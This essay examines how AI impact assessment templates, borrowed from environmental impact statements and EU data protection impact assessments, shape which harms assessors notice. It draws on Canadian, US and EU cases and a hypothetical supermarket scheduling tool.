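# How borrowed compliance templates shape which AI risks get noticed

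## What an assessment template does, and why its origin might matter

In an AI impact assessment, an organisation records what a system could do to people, usually before putting it into use. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways of reducing it. Using personal data adds points to a system's risk score, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, and officials have added more questions about such data over the years. Yet when Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the completed questionnaire for a visa-sorting system with what applicants wrote on Reddit, they found that the questionnaire did not adequately capture the months of waiting that applicants kept describing.

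One possible reason for a gap like that is where the form came from. Few of these instruments are designed from scratch. Some are based on the environmental impact assessment, a study of how a proposed project such as a pipeline would affect its surroundings, done before an authority approves it. Others are based on privacy impact assessments, which include the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that EU law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. A third model is conformity assessment, from product-safety law, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets set requirements before selling it. The newest instruments are frontier safety frameworks, which AI companies publish to set out how they will manage severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks borrow from biosafety levels and industrial risk thresholds.

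### The parts of a template

A template is the part of an assessment that stays the same from one system to the next. It consists of a trigger, a unit of assessment, a set of risk categories, the questions, the scoring, the rules for what counts as evidence, and the sign-off. An assessor can miss a harm because of any of these parts.

The trigger is the condition that obliges somebody to do an assessment. If that condition is never met, nobody writes anything down. *Assembling Accountability*, a report by Moss and colleagues (2021) from the research institute Data & Society, recounts how Canada's defence department decided that it did not need to submit an assessment for a hiring-diversity application because the software did not make the "final" decision on a candidate. The trigger also tends to determine when the assessment happens. Before launch, assessors have only test results, design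 records and earlier uses of similar systems to go on, and the effects that are hardest to predict may show up only after the system is in use.

The unit of assessment is whatever the assessor examines, such as a building project, a data-processing operation, a product or a model. An assessment organized this way has no place to record harm that no single unit produces. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, mention harms that arise from several layers of separately managed systems. They also discuss credit scores, which financial institutions developed for reselling debt and which now help decide housing applications and insurance premiums. Someone assessing the score as a financial tool would have had little reason to think about tenants.

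Risk categories are the headings under which an assessment lists harms. Assessors choose them during scoping, the early step when they decide which effects to examine. According to Data & Society's *Measuring Justice*, the 1970 environmental impact statement for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline covered ecological effects on people and wildlife but did not fully examine the social effects on Inuit life, even though Inuit leaders worried that the construction and the influx of workers would alter entire ways of life.

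The wording of the questions under each heading limits what an honest official can report. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions on the Canadian form invite a long written answer, so an official who spots a problem that fits none of the options has little room to describe it. The placement of a topic on the form also matters. In an assessment completed by Canada's immigration department (IRCC, 2023), processing times appear among the reasons for automating, as something the system will improve. Nothing in that question prompts officials to consider who might wait longer.

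Scoring turns the answers into a number or a level. On the Canadian form, weighted points add up to one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards a department must put in place. Adding up points can hide one grave answer among many mild ones. The kind of evidence a template accepts also affects which impacts get recorded. Watkins and colleagues give the example of a building development, whose effect on a city's tax base is much easier to measure than its effect on a neighbourhood's feeling of community. The effect on the tax base is therefore more likely to get an entry.

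At sign-off, somebody accepts the finished document. If the organisation that built or bought the system also approves the assessment, it can list a harm there and do nothing about it. Over time, such organisations may also come to define for themselves what an adequate assessment is, a process the legal scholars Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh call legal endogeneity.

### Harm and impact

Most of these failures involve a gap between what happens to people and what ends up in the record. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the harms people actually suffer from the impacts an assessment records. The organisation under scrutiny and the body that scrutinises it construct impacts by settling on categories that both can measure and act on. An impact is therefore a proxy for a harm, and may be a good or bad one.

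In the simplest case, water pollution, an environmental assessor estimates the level of pollutants in a river with and without a proposed project. The difference is the impact. The assessor does not directly measure the harms, which are the illnesses, the inedible crops and the river that people can no longer enjoy. If the project goes ahead, the world without it will never exist, so Metcalf and colleagues call the comparison as much a thought experiment as an empirical exercise. They still regard impacts as real. Pollutants are physically present in the river, and decades of research connect their levels to disease.

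Much less research of that kind exists for AI. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Kozlowska, 2021) gives the example of a company that allows the predictive quality of its face-recognition model to differ by at most 10% between, say, young Black women and older white men. The company can check that figure, but the figure will not show how repeated misrecognition affects a person, or even how much money it costs them.

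Much of the argument rests on two longer cases. In 2018 Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar, from which some 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed roughly 60 people in Myanmar and reported effects under headings taken from human rights law, such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. They did not mention the refugee crisis itself. Metcalf and colleagues found the word "genocide" twice in the report, once in a passage about accounts that Facebook had removed and once in a passage about remedies it could help to provide. The headings may partly explain what the report left out, but Facebook was also the client, and a client's wishes can shape a report too. Together with public pressure, the assessment led Facebook to remove pages and accounts linked to the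 Myanmar military, including the commander-in-chief's.

The other case is a scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The tool predicts whether somebody will report the child again and whether the child will end up in foster care. Virginia Eubanks, who studied the tool for her book *Automating Inequality*, objected that these outcomes record how neighbours, officials and judges have responded to families in the past, rather than abuse itself. She also met struggling parents who avoided voluntary help because another contact with the agency might raise their score. The county commissioned an audit of whether the predictions were equally accurate across racial groups, but such an audit has no obvious way to record families that stayed away.

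Metcalf and colleagues conclude from cases like these that the algorithmic impacts with the best-developed metrics are the most likely to be noticed. In practice, these are statistical disparities between groups, and in the United States mainly between groups protected by Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. This is a plausible reading of the research they survey, though they did not count impacts across a set of finished assessments.

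### How the older fields compare

*Assembling Accountability*, by Moss and colleagues, reviews the history of five kinds of assessment, using legislation, regulatory documents, scholarship and sample reports. It identifies ten components that all five share: a source of legitimacy, an accountable actor and a forum that can judge it, a catalysing event, a time frame, public access, public consultation, a method, assessors, impacts, and harms with their redress. The form these components take varies greatly between fields.

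| Field | What sets it off | What counts as an impact | Who sits in judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | A city government decides that it needs one | Change in the city's finances | Voters, at the next election |
| Environmental (US) | Federal or certain state funding, or a project that crosses state lines | Change in the availability and viability of environmental resources | The permitting agency, after public comment |
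| Human rights | A company volunteers, sometimes after damage to its reputation | Change in the general condition of rights in a place | The company itself |
| Data protection (EU) | Data processing that puts people's rights at high risk | Interference with the rights and freedoms of the people in the data | The national data protection authority |
| Privacy (US) | New or changed collection of identifiable personal information | Consequences for the agency if its data practices compromise people's privacy | No single body; other laws may bring fines |

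In the third column, the privacy row shows the impact falling on the agency, and only indirectly on the person whose privacy is at stake. The fiscal row is even further removed from the people affected. When Menlo Park, California, considered a large development in 2016, its consultants converted the quality of children's schooling, the safety of the streets and the kinds of jobs on offer into one figure, the effect on the city's budget. This let the council compare very different things, as it needed to, but it left out anything without a budget line. Moss and colleagues regard some loss of this kind as inevitable whenever assessors put diverse harms on a common scale.

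Several of the ten components lie outside the form. A government can copy a questionnaire without copying the agency that can refuse a permit, the public comment period, or the lawsuits that have refined what an adequate environmental assessment must contain. Critics of the Canadian form make roughly this complaint. Its yes/no answers produce a risk tier but don't show how officials arrived at them, and the form alone cannot provide a forum for questioning them. So "borrowing" can mean different things, and an AI assessment may have inherited an older field's headings without the institutions that checked what officials wrote under them.

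For each component, Moss and colleagues also list ways it can fail, such as consultation that nobody acts on or checklists that keep developers from engaging with real-world effects. They drew these possibilities from history and do not estimate how often each occurs. Their five fields do not include product-safety law, which appears only through the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act.

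### The claim and its tests

The suspicion that a template's origin matters combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that templates change what assessors notice, so the same person assessing the same system would list different harms on a different form. The second is that borrowed templates draw attention towards harms that are easy to audit and familiar from the field the template came from.

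Testing either one raises a problem that Metcalf and colleagues call the assessor's regress. An assessment is adequate if it detects the harms a system may cause, but finding out what those harms are requires an assessment. They propose bringing together enough kinds of expertise, including that of the people affected, in front of a forum with the authority to settle the matter. A researcher can instead use a record of harm that does not depend on the form, such as complaints, court cases, outside audits or the Reddit posts in the visa study. Das and colleagues do not treat those posts as representative of public opinion, however, and a long wait for a visa may be due more to the backlog than to the sorting software. A harm that a template misses counts against it only if the system plausibly contributed to that harm.

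The best evidence for the first claim would come from a comparison in which only the form varies. Johnson and Heidari came close in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study in which students worked with three real templates, from Microsoft, Canada and the US government's Chief Information Officers. A change to an existing form offers a rougher test. In 2023 Canada began requiring departments to evaluate effects on particular populations and by gender and age. If later assessments discuss older applicants where earlier ones for similar systems did not, the form has probably made a difference, although some of those entries may have been written only to fill a box. The claim would look weak if people listed much the same harms whichever form they used, or if the lists differed far more between lawyers and engineers than between templates. Finished assessments alone can't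 settle the question, because officials may notice more than they write down.

The second claim needs more support because it is about where the gaps fall. If a template's origin matters, an AI assessment should have blind spots similar to those of the template it came from. A form adapted from privacy review should be good at catching leaks but poor at catching delays. One adapted from product safety should be good at catching malfunctions but poor at catching harm from a system that works exactly as specified. Face recognition can cause harm in both ways, as Moss and colleagues point out. A false match can put an innocent person in jail, and an accurate system can frighten people away from a protest.

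Templates written specifically for AI are the natural comparison for borrowed ones. If both miss the same harms, a template's origin explains very little, and the cause may instead be the reach of the law, the organisation's interests or a lack of data. Cases in which a borrowed template drew attention to harms that AI developers had been ignoring would also count against the general claim that borrowing causes harms to be missed.

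A risk can also be easy to audit without being familiar from earlier kinds of assessment. Differences in error rates between demographic groups are easy to audit, but the practice of checking for them comes from computer science research and American discrimination law, not from environmental or privacy assessment. An AI assessment full of error-rate tables would therefore be good evidence that measurable risks get attention, but almost no evidence about the effect of borrowing templates.

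## What AI assessment took from environmental impact statements

The effects of borrowing are easiest to trace when the designers of an AI assessment said what they based it on. In 2018 the AI Now Institute in New York proposed that public agencies assess their algorithms before using them, and it cited the environmental impact statement as a precedent. The proposal kept most of the environmental procedure but left out the comparison with alternatives. Several later schemes also gave the public and the courts little role.

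### The environmental procedure, step by step

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to write environmental impact statements. While Congress was considering the act, some supporters feared that a national environmental policy would be an "empty utterance" unless something made agencies follow it, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1972) recounts. Witnesses repeatedly brought up a disastrous oil blowout from offshore wells in early 1969. The impact statement put pressure on agencies to follow the policy by requiring them to describe in writing an action's environmental effects before taking it. The procedure is therefore aimed at agencies that are busy with their own missions and give no thought to the damage.

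The National Environmental Policy Act requires an environmental impact statement for a "major federal action" that would significantly affect the human environment. Federal permits and funding count, so a private pipeline can fall under the Act. Most actions never get a full statement. Agencies keep lists of the kinds of action that normally do no significant harm, called categorical exclusions, and they write a shorter environmental assessment when they don't expect significant effects or are unsure. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) puts the historical shares at 95% or more for exclusions, about 4% for the shorter assessments and 1% or less for full statements.

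A full statement starts with a public notice, which opens the scoping stage. NASA's *What is an Environmental Impact Statement?* explains that people can then comment on the proposal, the alternatives, and the issues and impacts the agency should analyse. Outsiders can therefore suggest topics before the agency has decided what the statement will cover.

Next the agency compares alternatives. The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, as Congress amended it in 2025, requires the agency to consider a reasonable range of feasible options and to analyze any environmental harm from doing nothing. For a highway, the options might be taking a different route, widening an existing road, or building no road. They must all meet the "purpose and need" of the proposal, which gives the agency some control over the outcome. If it describes the need as a new road, a railway doesn't qualify.

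When AI Now made its proposal, federal rules also required the agency to release a draft environmental impact statement for comment. In the final statement, the agency either changed the plan or explained why a comment didn't justify a change. It then published a record of its decision.

Opponents could then go to court, as they still can. The judge reviews the agency's record and asks whether its analysis was reasonable. The judge does not decide whether the project is a good idea, because the Act, in the Supreme Court's words, "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". If the agency broke the law, the judge usually cancels its decision. Fewer than 1% of actions under NEPA have ended up in court, but the Congressional Research Service also cites a study of selected major transport projects in which 28% of those needing a full statement were litigated. Officials writing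 a full statement therefore have good reason to expect a hostile reader.

The Act tells agencies to develop methods for giving "presently unquantified environmental amenities and values" appropriate consideration alongside economic and technical factors. Impact assessment's bias towards what is easy to count therefore can't have come from the text of the law, and it may not be inevitable. Agencies have often failed to give these values such consideration, as in the Alaska pipeline statement's treatment of Inuit life.

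The procedure was stronger when AI Now borrowed from it in 2018 than it is today. In 2023 Congress limited most full statements to 150 pages and two years of work. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, withdrew the common rules and left each agency to write its own. The Act still requires agencies to invite comments when they announce a full statement, but arrangements for comment beyond that vary by agency. In *What's Left of NEPA?*, Farber (2026) judges that the past three years have "dramatically weakened" the law.

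### What the 2018 proposal kept

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) wrote the AI Now proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, for public agencies that use "automated decision systems", such as software that scores criminal defendants or evaluates teachers. They admired the National Environmental Policy Act's record of making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complicated science. They also drew on privacy, data protection and human rights assessments.

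| Step | Environmental procedure, as of 2018 | AI Now proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A major federal action with significant effects | Any automated decision system, as each agency publicly defines the term |
| Scoping | Public comment on what to analyse | The agency lists potential harms and talks to affected communities early |
| Alternatives | Required, including doing nothing | Not required |
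| Comment | On a draft statement | On the agency's definition, disclosures and self-assessment |
| Challenge | In federal court | Before an oversight body or in court |
| After approval | A supplement if the plan or the known facts change significantly | Access for outside researchers, and regular renewal, perhaps every two years |

The timing is copied directly from environmental impact statements. Agencies would publish their assessment before committing to a system, while the public could still object. Reisman and colleagues extended this to systems that agencies acquire without buying, because the data company Palantir had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, and the lack of a purchase made the software less visible to the city council.

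The designers of AI impact assessments changed the trigger, the rule for which systems must be assessed, more than they changed other parts of the environmental model. They also saw a risk in borrowing a definition from EU data protection law, which describes automated profiling as the evaluation of a person. Some predictive policing tools forecast crime by location and don't profile anyone in particular. An agency that copied the EU definition would never assess these tools, even though they could send more police into some communities than others.

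The proposal requires an agency to explain why its system would have a net positive effect on the communities concerned, and it lets the public object to the whole idea. But it doesn't require anyone to compare the system with alternatives such as more caseworkers, a simpler rule or the existing process. Without that comparison, an assessment mostly lists faults in the software. It can also make a system look worse than it is, since a 10% error rate may be lower than the staff's.

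Later schemes dropped other parts of the environmental template. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) describes Canada's questionnaire as a self-assessment tool. A 2019 US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, relied on the Federal Trade Commission to oversee companies' reports but barely specified how the public could see or contest them. The draft EU rules of 2021 required checks on higher-risk systems before deployment but gave affected people few clear opportunities to dispute the results. All three schemes kept the paperwork but lost the outside reader. The environmental template had one, so the loss can't be blamed on it.

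### One project and one approval

An environmental impact statement normally examines a single proposed action. This works well for a bridge, which has a location, a design and an approval date, and stays much the same for decades once built.

An AI system may change every few months. Renewing the assessment every two years helps, but Reisman and colleagues would let an agency make only minimal updates if neither the system nor its setting had changed significantly. Someone must then decide which changes are significant. A new version of a model may look minor to the engineers and still treat one group of applicants differently. Environmental agencies must also decide when new activity calls for more analysis, and people regularly sue them over those decisions.

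Reuse also makes an AI tool harder to contest than a dam, whose location is known, because people may have to prove where the tool is used. In a case that Metcalf and colleagues discuss, Black video creators sued YouTube and its owner, Google, alleging that YouTube's filters discriminated against them. As evidence, they cited Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team and who, they argued, had complained about biased filtering tools. The court replied that it could not know whether YouTube used the same tools.

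Systems also have combined effects. Reisman and colleagues wanted assessors to look beyond the software to the judges and police officers who supply its inputs and interpret its outputs, but each assessment would still cover only one system. If three agencies gave a family a fraud score, a housing score and a child-welfare score, three separate assessments would cover the scoring systems, and no official would be responsible for examining their combined effect on the family.

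Environmental assessors have long called this problem cumulative effects. One new well may take a harmless amount of water from a river that fifty wells would drain. The federal rules of 1978 required agencies to consider cumulative effects as well as direct and indirect ones. Hart (2022) notes in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* that plaintiffs have sued agencies for leaving out one or another of these types. The project-based form therefore had this weakness from the start, and regulators and litigants had to address it.

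The Congressional Research Service reports that agencies completed 192,707 NEPA reviews of projects and activities funded by the 2009 economic stimulus law. They handled 184,733 of them, about 96%, through categorical exclusions. Another 7,133 got the shorter environmental assessment and 841 a full impact statement. Agencies typically write no separate analysis for an excluded project, so most of these reviews probably included no study of the project's effects, alone or combined with those of neighbouring projects. The figures don't measure missed damage, since many of the projects were presumably trivial and agencies can make exceptions in unusual circumstances.

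That fix has been weaker since 2025, when the 1978 rules disappeared along with the rest and the Supreme Court confirmed that agencies have substantial discretion over which impacts to study. Agencies can still assess a whole programme or region first and the individual projects afterwards. A city could likewise assess all the scoring tools in its welfare offices together, then each one individually. The AI Now proposal doesn't require this, although its public list of systems would at least let outsiders see how many there were.

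The environmental precedent only partly explains this defect. Agencies usually acquire software one contract at a time, and a form designed from scratch would probably have been organized by contract too. The precedent made that choice look normal. But environmental assessment also had a name for the problem and a partial remedy, and AI assessment adopted neither.

### Harms that nobody foresaw

Christian Sandvig, a researcher at the University of Michigan, raised a more basic objection in his testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (published on openparliament.ca). He said that algorithmic impact assessments draw on environmental ones, and that the versions he had seen assume an assessment is possible. He divided the harms of algorithms into those people can foresee and those they can't, and feared that the second group is "quite large". He pointed out that many scandals involved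 results nobody would have wanted, but acknowledged that an assessment might have made some developers think harder and build something different.

Several well-known cases are less surprising than they seem. Metcalf and colleagues describe how German journalists tested a hiring system that scored candidates' personalities from video. Adding a bookcase to the background or changing the tint of the picture altered the scores significantly. Presumably no designer intended this, and a committee filling in a form might not have thought of it. But the vendor could have found it before selling the product by doing what the journalists did, which was to change the video and compare the scores.

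In other cases somebody probably knew about the harm, or easily could have. In 2016 reporters revealed that Facebook let advertisers hide their adverts from users with certain "ethnic affinities". The company defended the feature, then removed it from housing, credit and job adverts about three months later. A lawyer familiar with housing discrimination would have foreseen the problem. Facebook also concealed internal research indicating that Instagram was causing emotional harm to younger users. Metcalf and colleagues add that companies have a reason not to investigate, because the law can hold them liable for dangers they knew about or could have foreseen. Some of the harms in Sandvig's second group may be there because companies didn't want to look for them.

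Some harms do fit his description, such as the spread of credit scores from lending to housing. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (Rakova and Dobbe, 2023) argues that the wider environmental effects of algorithms are emergent, meaning they arise from the relations between a system, the institutions around it and the natural environment. If this is right, examining the software more closely before launch won't reveal those effects.

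Nobody has counted how many harms could have been foreseen and how many could not, and cases like the bookcase are easy to call foreseeable once someone has found them. Still, Sandvig's objection is strongest against an assessment that ends when the agency approves the system. Reisman and colleagues' plan partly addresses this by giving outside researchers ongoing access that starts soon after launch, for example within six months. They admitted that this could become an unfunded burden on the researchers and communities doing the checking.

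Copying the current environmental law would make the problem worse. *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, records that the original version of NEPA required agencies to report "the environmental impact of the proposed action". Since 2023 the Act has required them to report "reasonably foreseeable" effects. When deciding how thorough a review should be, an agency also doesn't have to do new scientific or technical research unless it is essential to choosing between alternatives and the cost and time are reasonable. That may be sensible for a dam on a well-studied river, but new testing is often the only way to find out what an AI system does. An agency with this exemption could skip the test that exposed the bookcase effect.

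### How lawsuits added environmental justice

Assessors using environmental impact statements also got better at noticing some harms after people had suffered them. Developers had long put polluting projects in already degraded places where disadvantaged communities lived. An assessor could describe the pollution accurately without explaining why the same neighbourhoods kept receiving it.

According to Metcalf and colleagues, affected communities and their advocates changed this by using NEPA to sue the agency that had accepted an assessment. This was easier than suing the developer, because a claim against a private company requires proof of a more direct material harm. Plaintiffs could argue that the assessment ignored an important effect, measured it badly, or led the agency to approve a project when a less harmful alternative was available. These lawsuits, along with growing public anger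 about environmental racism, led President Clinton to sign an executive order in 1994 that made agencies consider environmental justice. New organisations formed to bring cases, and even some of the cases they lost helped establish what a complete assessment should include.

The account doesn't separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the wider political movement, and the order came from a president. The lesson also wasn't always applied. Reisman and colleagues cite a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose environmental assessment failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. The residents reached a settlement in 2015, two decades after the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

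AI assessments have had fewer ways to improve. US federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a "concrete and particularized" injury. In *Spokeo*, a 2016 case about a company that had published inaccurate information about people, the Supreme Court held that a "bare procedural violation" was not enough. Many algorithmic harms are spread thinly across a group, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. Metcalf and colleagues hope that mandatory assessments would give people procedural rights to defend, as NEPA does. *Spokeo* suggests that people would still have to show a recognisable injury to enforce those rights in federal court.

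None of the three assessment schemes that Metcalf and colleagues reviewed in 2022 clearly allowed affected people to argue before a judge that an assessment had left them out. Other routes have brought real gains. Drivers for Uber and Ola used EU data protection law to make the companies disclose data about their earnings, work assignments and suspensions, and the logic behind its use. Laws in Illinois and California let people sue over specific harms involving their data. Canada's officials have added questions to their assessment form without a court telling them to. But a driver who wins access to data hasn't changed what the next assessor must examine, and officials add only the questions they consider worthwhile.

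### A duty to act on the findings

A successful NEPA lawsuit can make an agency study a harm properly, but the agency may then approve the same project. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholar Sonia Katyal proposed a "human impact statement" for companies that use algorithms, built on a commitment to accountability and non-discrimination that would be "substantive, rather than procedural". For that commitment, she drew on California law, which calls for the fair treatment of people of all races, cultures and income levels.

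Katyal's proposal also restores the step that AI Now left out. Following Andrew Selbst's work on predictive policing, she would have a company identify the groups its system may affect and study how errors and decisions fall on each. The company would then look for less discriminatory alternatives, such as predicting a different outcome or using different data, describe each in enough detail for a reviewer to compare them, and justify its choice. One person would be responsible for compliance and another for the algorithm, an idea she took from EU data protection law. More testing would follow the first round.

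Her alternatives are mostly different designs for an algorithm, and they don't include using no algorithm. The groups are defined by characteristics such as race, gender and national origin. A system that made everyone wait six months could pass. In that respect, her statement reflects discrimination law more than environmental law.

It is also unclear who would enforce the duty. The California provision is part of public law, but Katyal was writing about self-regulation, which she chose because she saw little prospect of government action, not because she thought it would work better. Under self-regulation, a company would in effect promise the public that it will be fair and then judge for itself whether it has kept the promise. Katyal warned that a thorough statement could be slow and expensive to produce, and that the company's interests could shape its contents. As a remedy, she proposed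 using a 2016 federal law, which shields some whistleblowers from trade-secret claims, to protect employees who report what the statement leaves out.

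## What AI assessment took from privacy impact assessments

Many European organisations had to assess AI systems before any law on AI required it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) since it took effect in 2018. This duty applies to much of AI because software that makes decisions about people nearly always processes personal data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 added a separate assessment of fundamental rights, and organisations can now copy parts of it from their DPIA. Some companies have extended their privacy forms to cover AI in general. A DPIA contains detailed questions about data and one very broad question about people's rights, so its value for AI depends heavily on how assessors answer the broad one.

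### The DPIA, step by step

A DPIA starts with screening. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an assessment when processing, particularly with new technologies, is likely to pose a "high risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons". The Article names a few cases, such as automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In other cases the organisation has to judge the risk. Guidelines from EU regulators list warning signs, including scoring people and using data about people who can't easily object, such as employees. *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 29 people who had worked on DPIAs, mostly in large organisations. Twenty-five of them used a checklist for screening, and 13 said only about a quarter of the processing they screened went on to a full DPIA.

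In a full DPIA, the organisation first describes the processing and its purpose, including which data it collects, who receives them and how long it keeps them. It then assesses necessity and proportionality: whether it needs the processing for its purpose, and whether the intrusion is reasonable given that purpose. This assessment is the closest a DPIA comes to the comparison of alternatives in an environmental impact statement. A company may have to explain why it can't achieve its purpose with less data, but it usually doesn't have to justify the purpose itself.

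The assessment then sets out the risks to individuals and the measures for reducing them, such as encryption or earlier deletion. The organisation must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives.

If the risk is still high after these measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before processing begins. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to fourteen in complex cases, and it can ban the processing. The DPIA gives affected people no clear way to contest an assessment, but unlike the AI schemes that Metcalf and colleagues reviewed, it involves an outside body with the power to intervene. However, the organisation must consult the authority only when its own assessment concludes that a high risk remains.

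### Harms that need no personal data

A DPIA assesses a processing operation. If a system uses no personal data, the GDPR doesn't require a DPIA, however much damage the system could do. Traffic software that sends lorries past a school all day wouldn't need one if it relied only on anonymous vehicle counts. The crime forecasts by location that worried AI Now could fall outside the requirement for the same reason. In a legal opinion on the draft AI Act, the consultancy AWO (2023) concluded that the law doesn't require DPIAs in some situations where AI could put fundamental rights at significant risk.

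Even when a system uses personal data, the harm it causes may have little to do with the data. A chatbot that gives someone the wrong dose for a medicine can injure them without leaking or storing anything. The harm may also fall on somebody who isn't in the data. Article 35 bases the requirement for a DPIA on risks to "natural persons", but its list of what a DPIA must contain refers to risks to "data subjects", the people the data are about.

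Which AI systems need a DPIA also depends on what counts as personal data, and that may change. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a European non-profit law group, describes a proposal to focus the definition on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the individuals. The proposal was still under negotiation in May 2026. ECNL expects some companies to argue that the data in their AI systems are therefore not personal. If they succeeded, they would no longer need a DPIA for those systems, even though the systems would affect people as before.

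Following the data has advantages too. The EU guidelines treat combining datasets as a warning sign, so a DPIA can pick up a risk that arises between two systems, which a project-based environmental form could easily miss. A DPIA is also good at exposing secrecy, because one of the first things a privacy assessor asks is whether people know what an organisation is doing with their data. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025) describes RisCanvi, a protocol that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to predict whether inmates will reoffend. For years the authorities didn't tell inmates how the assessment worked or what its results could mean for them.

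### A scheduling tool on the form

Suppose a supermarket chain buys an AI tool that forecasts how busy each shop will be and assigns staff to shifts. The tool uses past sales, workers' stated availability, their clocking-in records and how fast they scan items at the till. The chain would probably need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) because the tool scores employees.

DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form that combines a DPIA with a fundamental rights assessment, illustrates the questions. It begins with the personal data, the processing operations, the AI system and the organisations involved. While describing the data, somebody at the supermarket might notice that the availability field contains medical information, such as a note that a cashier can't work nights because of her medication. The form has a heading for such sensitive data.

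The minimisation heading covers collecting no more data than the purpose requires, so the assessor would have to consider whether the tool needs scanning speeds at all. Under the storage heading, the assessor should set a date for deleting old clocking-in records. Other headings cover people's rights to see and correct their data, so the chain would need a way for a cashier to fix a shift wrongly recorded as missed. These checks could make a real difference to her, especially if the tool gives fewer hours to people it rates as unreliable.

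But the tool could also give her 32 hours one week and 14 the next, at two days' notice, using data that are accurate, secure and lawfully collected. Her income would become unpredictable and she would struggle to arrange childcare. None of the headings on data would lead the assessor to consider this. An assessor who thought of it anyway could enter it under "Risks to people", which takes up about two pages, or argue that the processing is out of proportion to its purpose.

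An assessor could also easily overlook managers' loss of discretion. Before the chain bought the scheduling software, a manager could rearrange the week for someone with a sick child. Data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by software, so the assessor would probably check that a manager approves each schedule. But a manager could approve every schedule and still have lost the freedom to change it, for instance because head office tracks departures from the software's plan.

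Effects on the workforce as a whole are even harder to fit into the form. If the tool lets the chain replace full-time jobs with short shifts, all its employees may lose bargaining power, and so may people who apply next year and have no data in the system yet. An assessor who considers the risk to each person separately may find only modest effects, and the form gives no obvious reason to add them up.

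The gaps carry over into the later steps. An assessor who records excessive data collection will propose collecting less. One who records unstable hours might propose two weeks' notice of shifts or a guaranteed minimum number of hours, but probably won't find either on a list of privacy safeguards. In Hansen and colleagues' survey, 21 of the 29 respondents chose measures from an internal list, and the same number drew on established technical and organisational measures. If nobody records unstable hours as a risk, the chain also has no reason to consult the regulator about them.

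A small design change could avoid the DPIA altogether. The software could forecast only how many cashiers each shop needs every hour, based on total sales, and leave managers to assign the shifts. The forecast would then involve no personal data, but the cashiers' hours could be just as unstable.

### How far assessors use the words "rights and freedoms"

One reply is that a DPIA that ignored unstable hours would be a bad DPIA. Article 35 refers to "rights and freedoms" in general, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the right to fair working conditions. The preamble to the GDPR lists discrimination, financial loss and other economic or social disadvantages as possible results of processing. This reading of the law is convincing, at least for people whose data the organisation uses. The supermarket's assessor would be entitled to put working hours at the top of the list.

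Not all regulators describe the DPIA so broadly. Hansen and colleagues quote the German data protection authorities, who define it as a tool for dealing with risks to people's rights and freedoms. They also quote CNIL, the French authority, which presents it as a way for organisations to show that they follow privacy principles, so that "data subjects retain control over their personal data". An assessment with CNIL's aim could miss a cashier's lack of control over her working week, since she could still have complete control over her data.

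Researchers' methods for DPIAs also tend to start from data. One of the first, by Felix Bieker and colleagues, has assessors check a system against six goals. Confidentiality, integrity and availability come from information security. The other three are transparency, unlinkability (keeping data from different contexts apart) and intervenability (letting people step in, for example to correct a record). An assessor could work through all six carefully without considering how the system affects people's working hours.

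AWO judged that DPIAs arguably should cover fundamental rights but in practice probably emphasise data security and confidentiality. This was a legal opinion, and AWO didn't count the risks in a sample of DPIAs. Such a count would be difficult because organisations seldom publish their DPIAs. Only two of Hansen and colleagues' 29 respondents said their organisation did.

The survey shows that little in the usual process would push an assessor beyond familiar risks. Twenty-six respondents worked from a text template. To identify risks, roughly two-thirds used an internal list, and similar shares each used a risk management framework or asked colleagues. Almost a third consulted earlier DPIAs. Only five said representatives of the affected people took part, although a works council, for example, would probably have raised the cashiers' hours early on.

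When Hansen and colleagues asked about the biggest difficulties, 23 respondents chose the complexity of the data processing, 17 chose a lack of time, and only five chose identifying risks. Respondents may be good at identifying risks, or they may not know which ones they miss. The survey questions covered procedure, not which harms people wrote down, so the results can't show which explanation is right. Respondents came largely through professional networks and were probably more interested in data protection than most people who fill in these forms.

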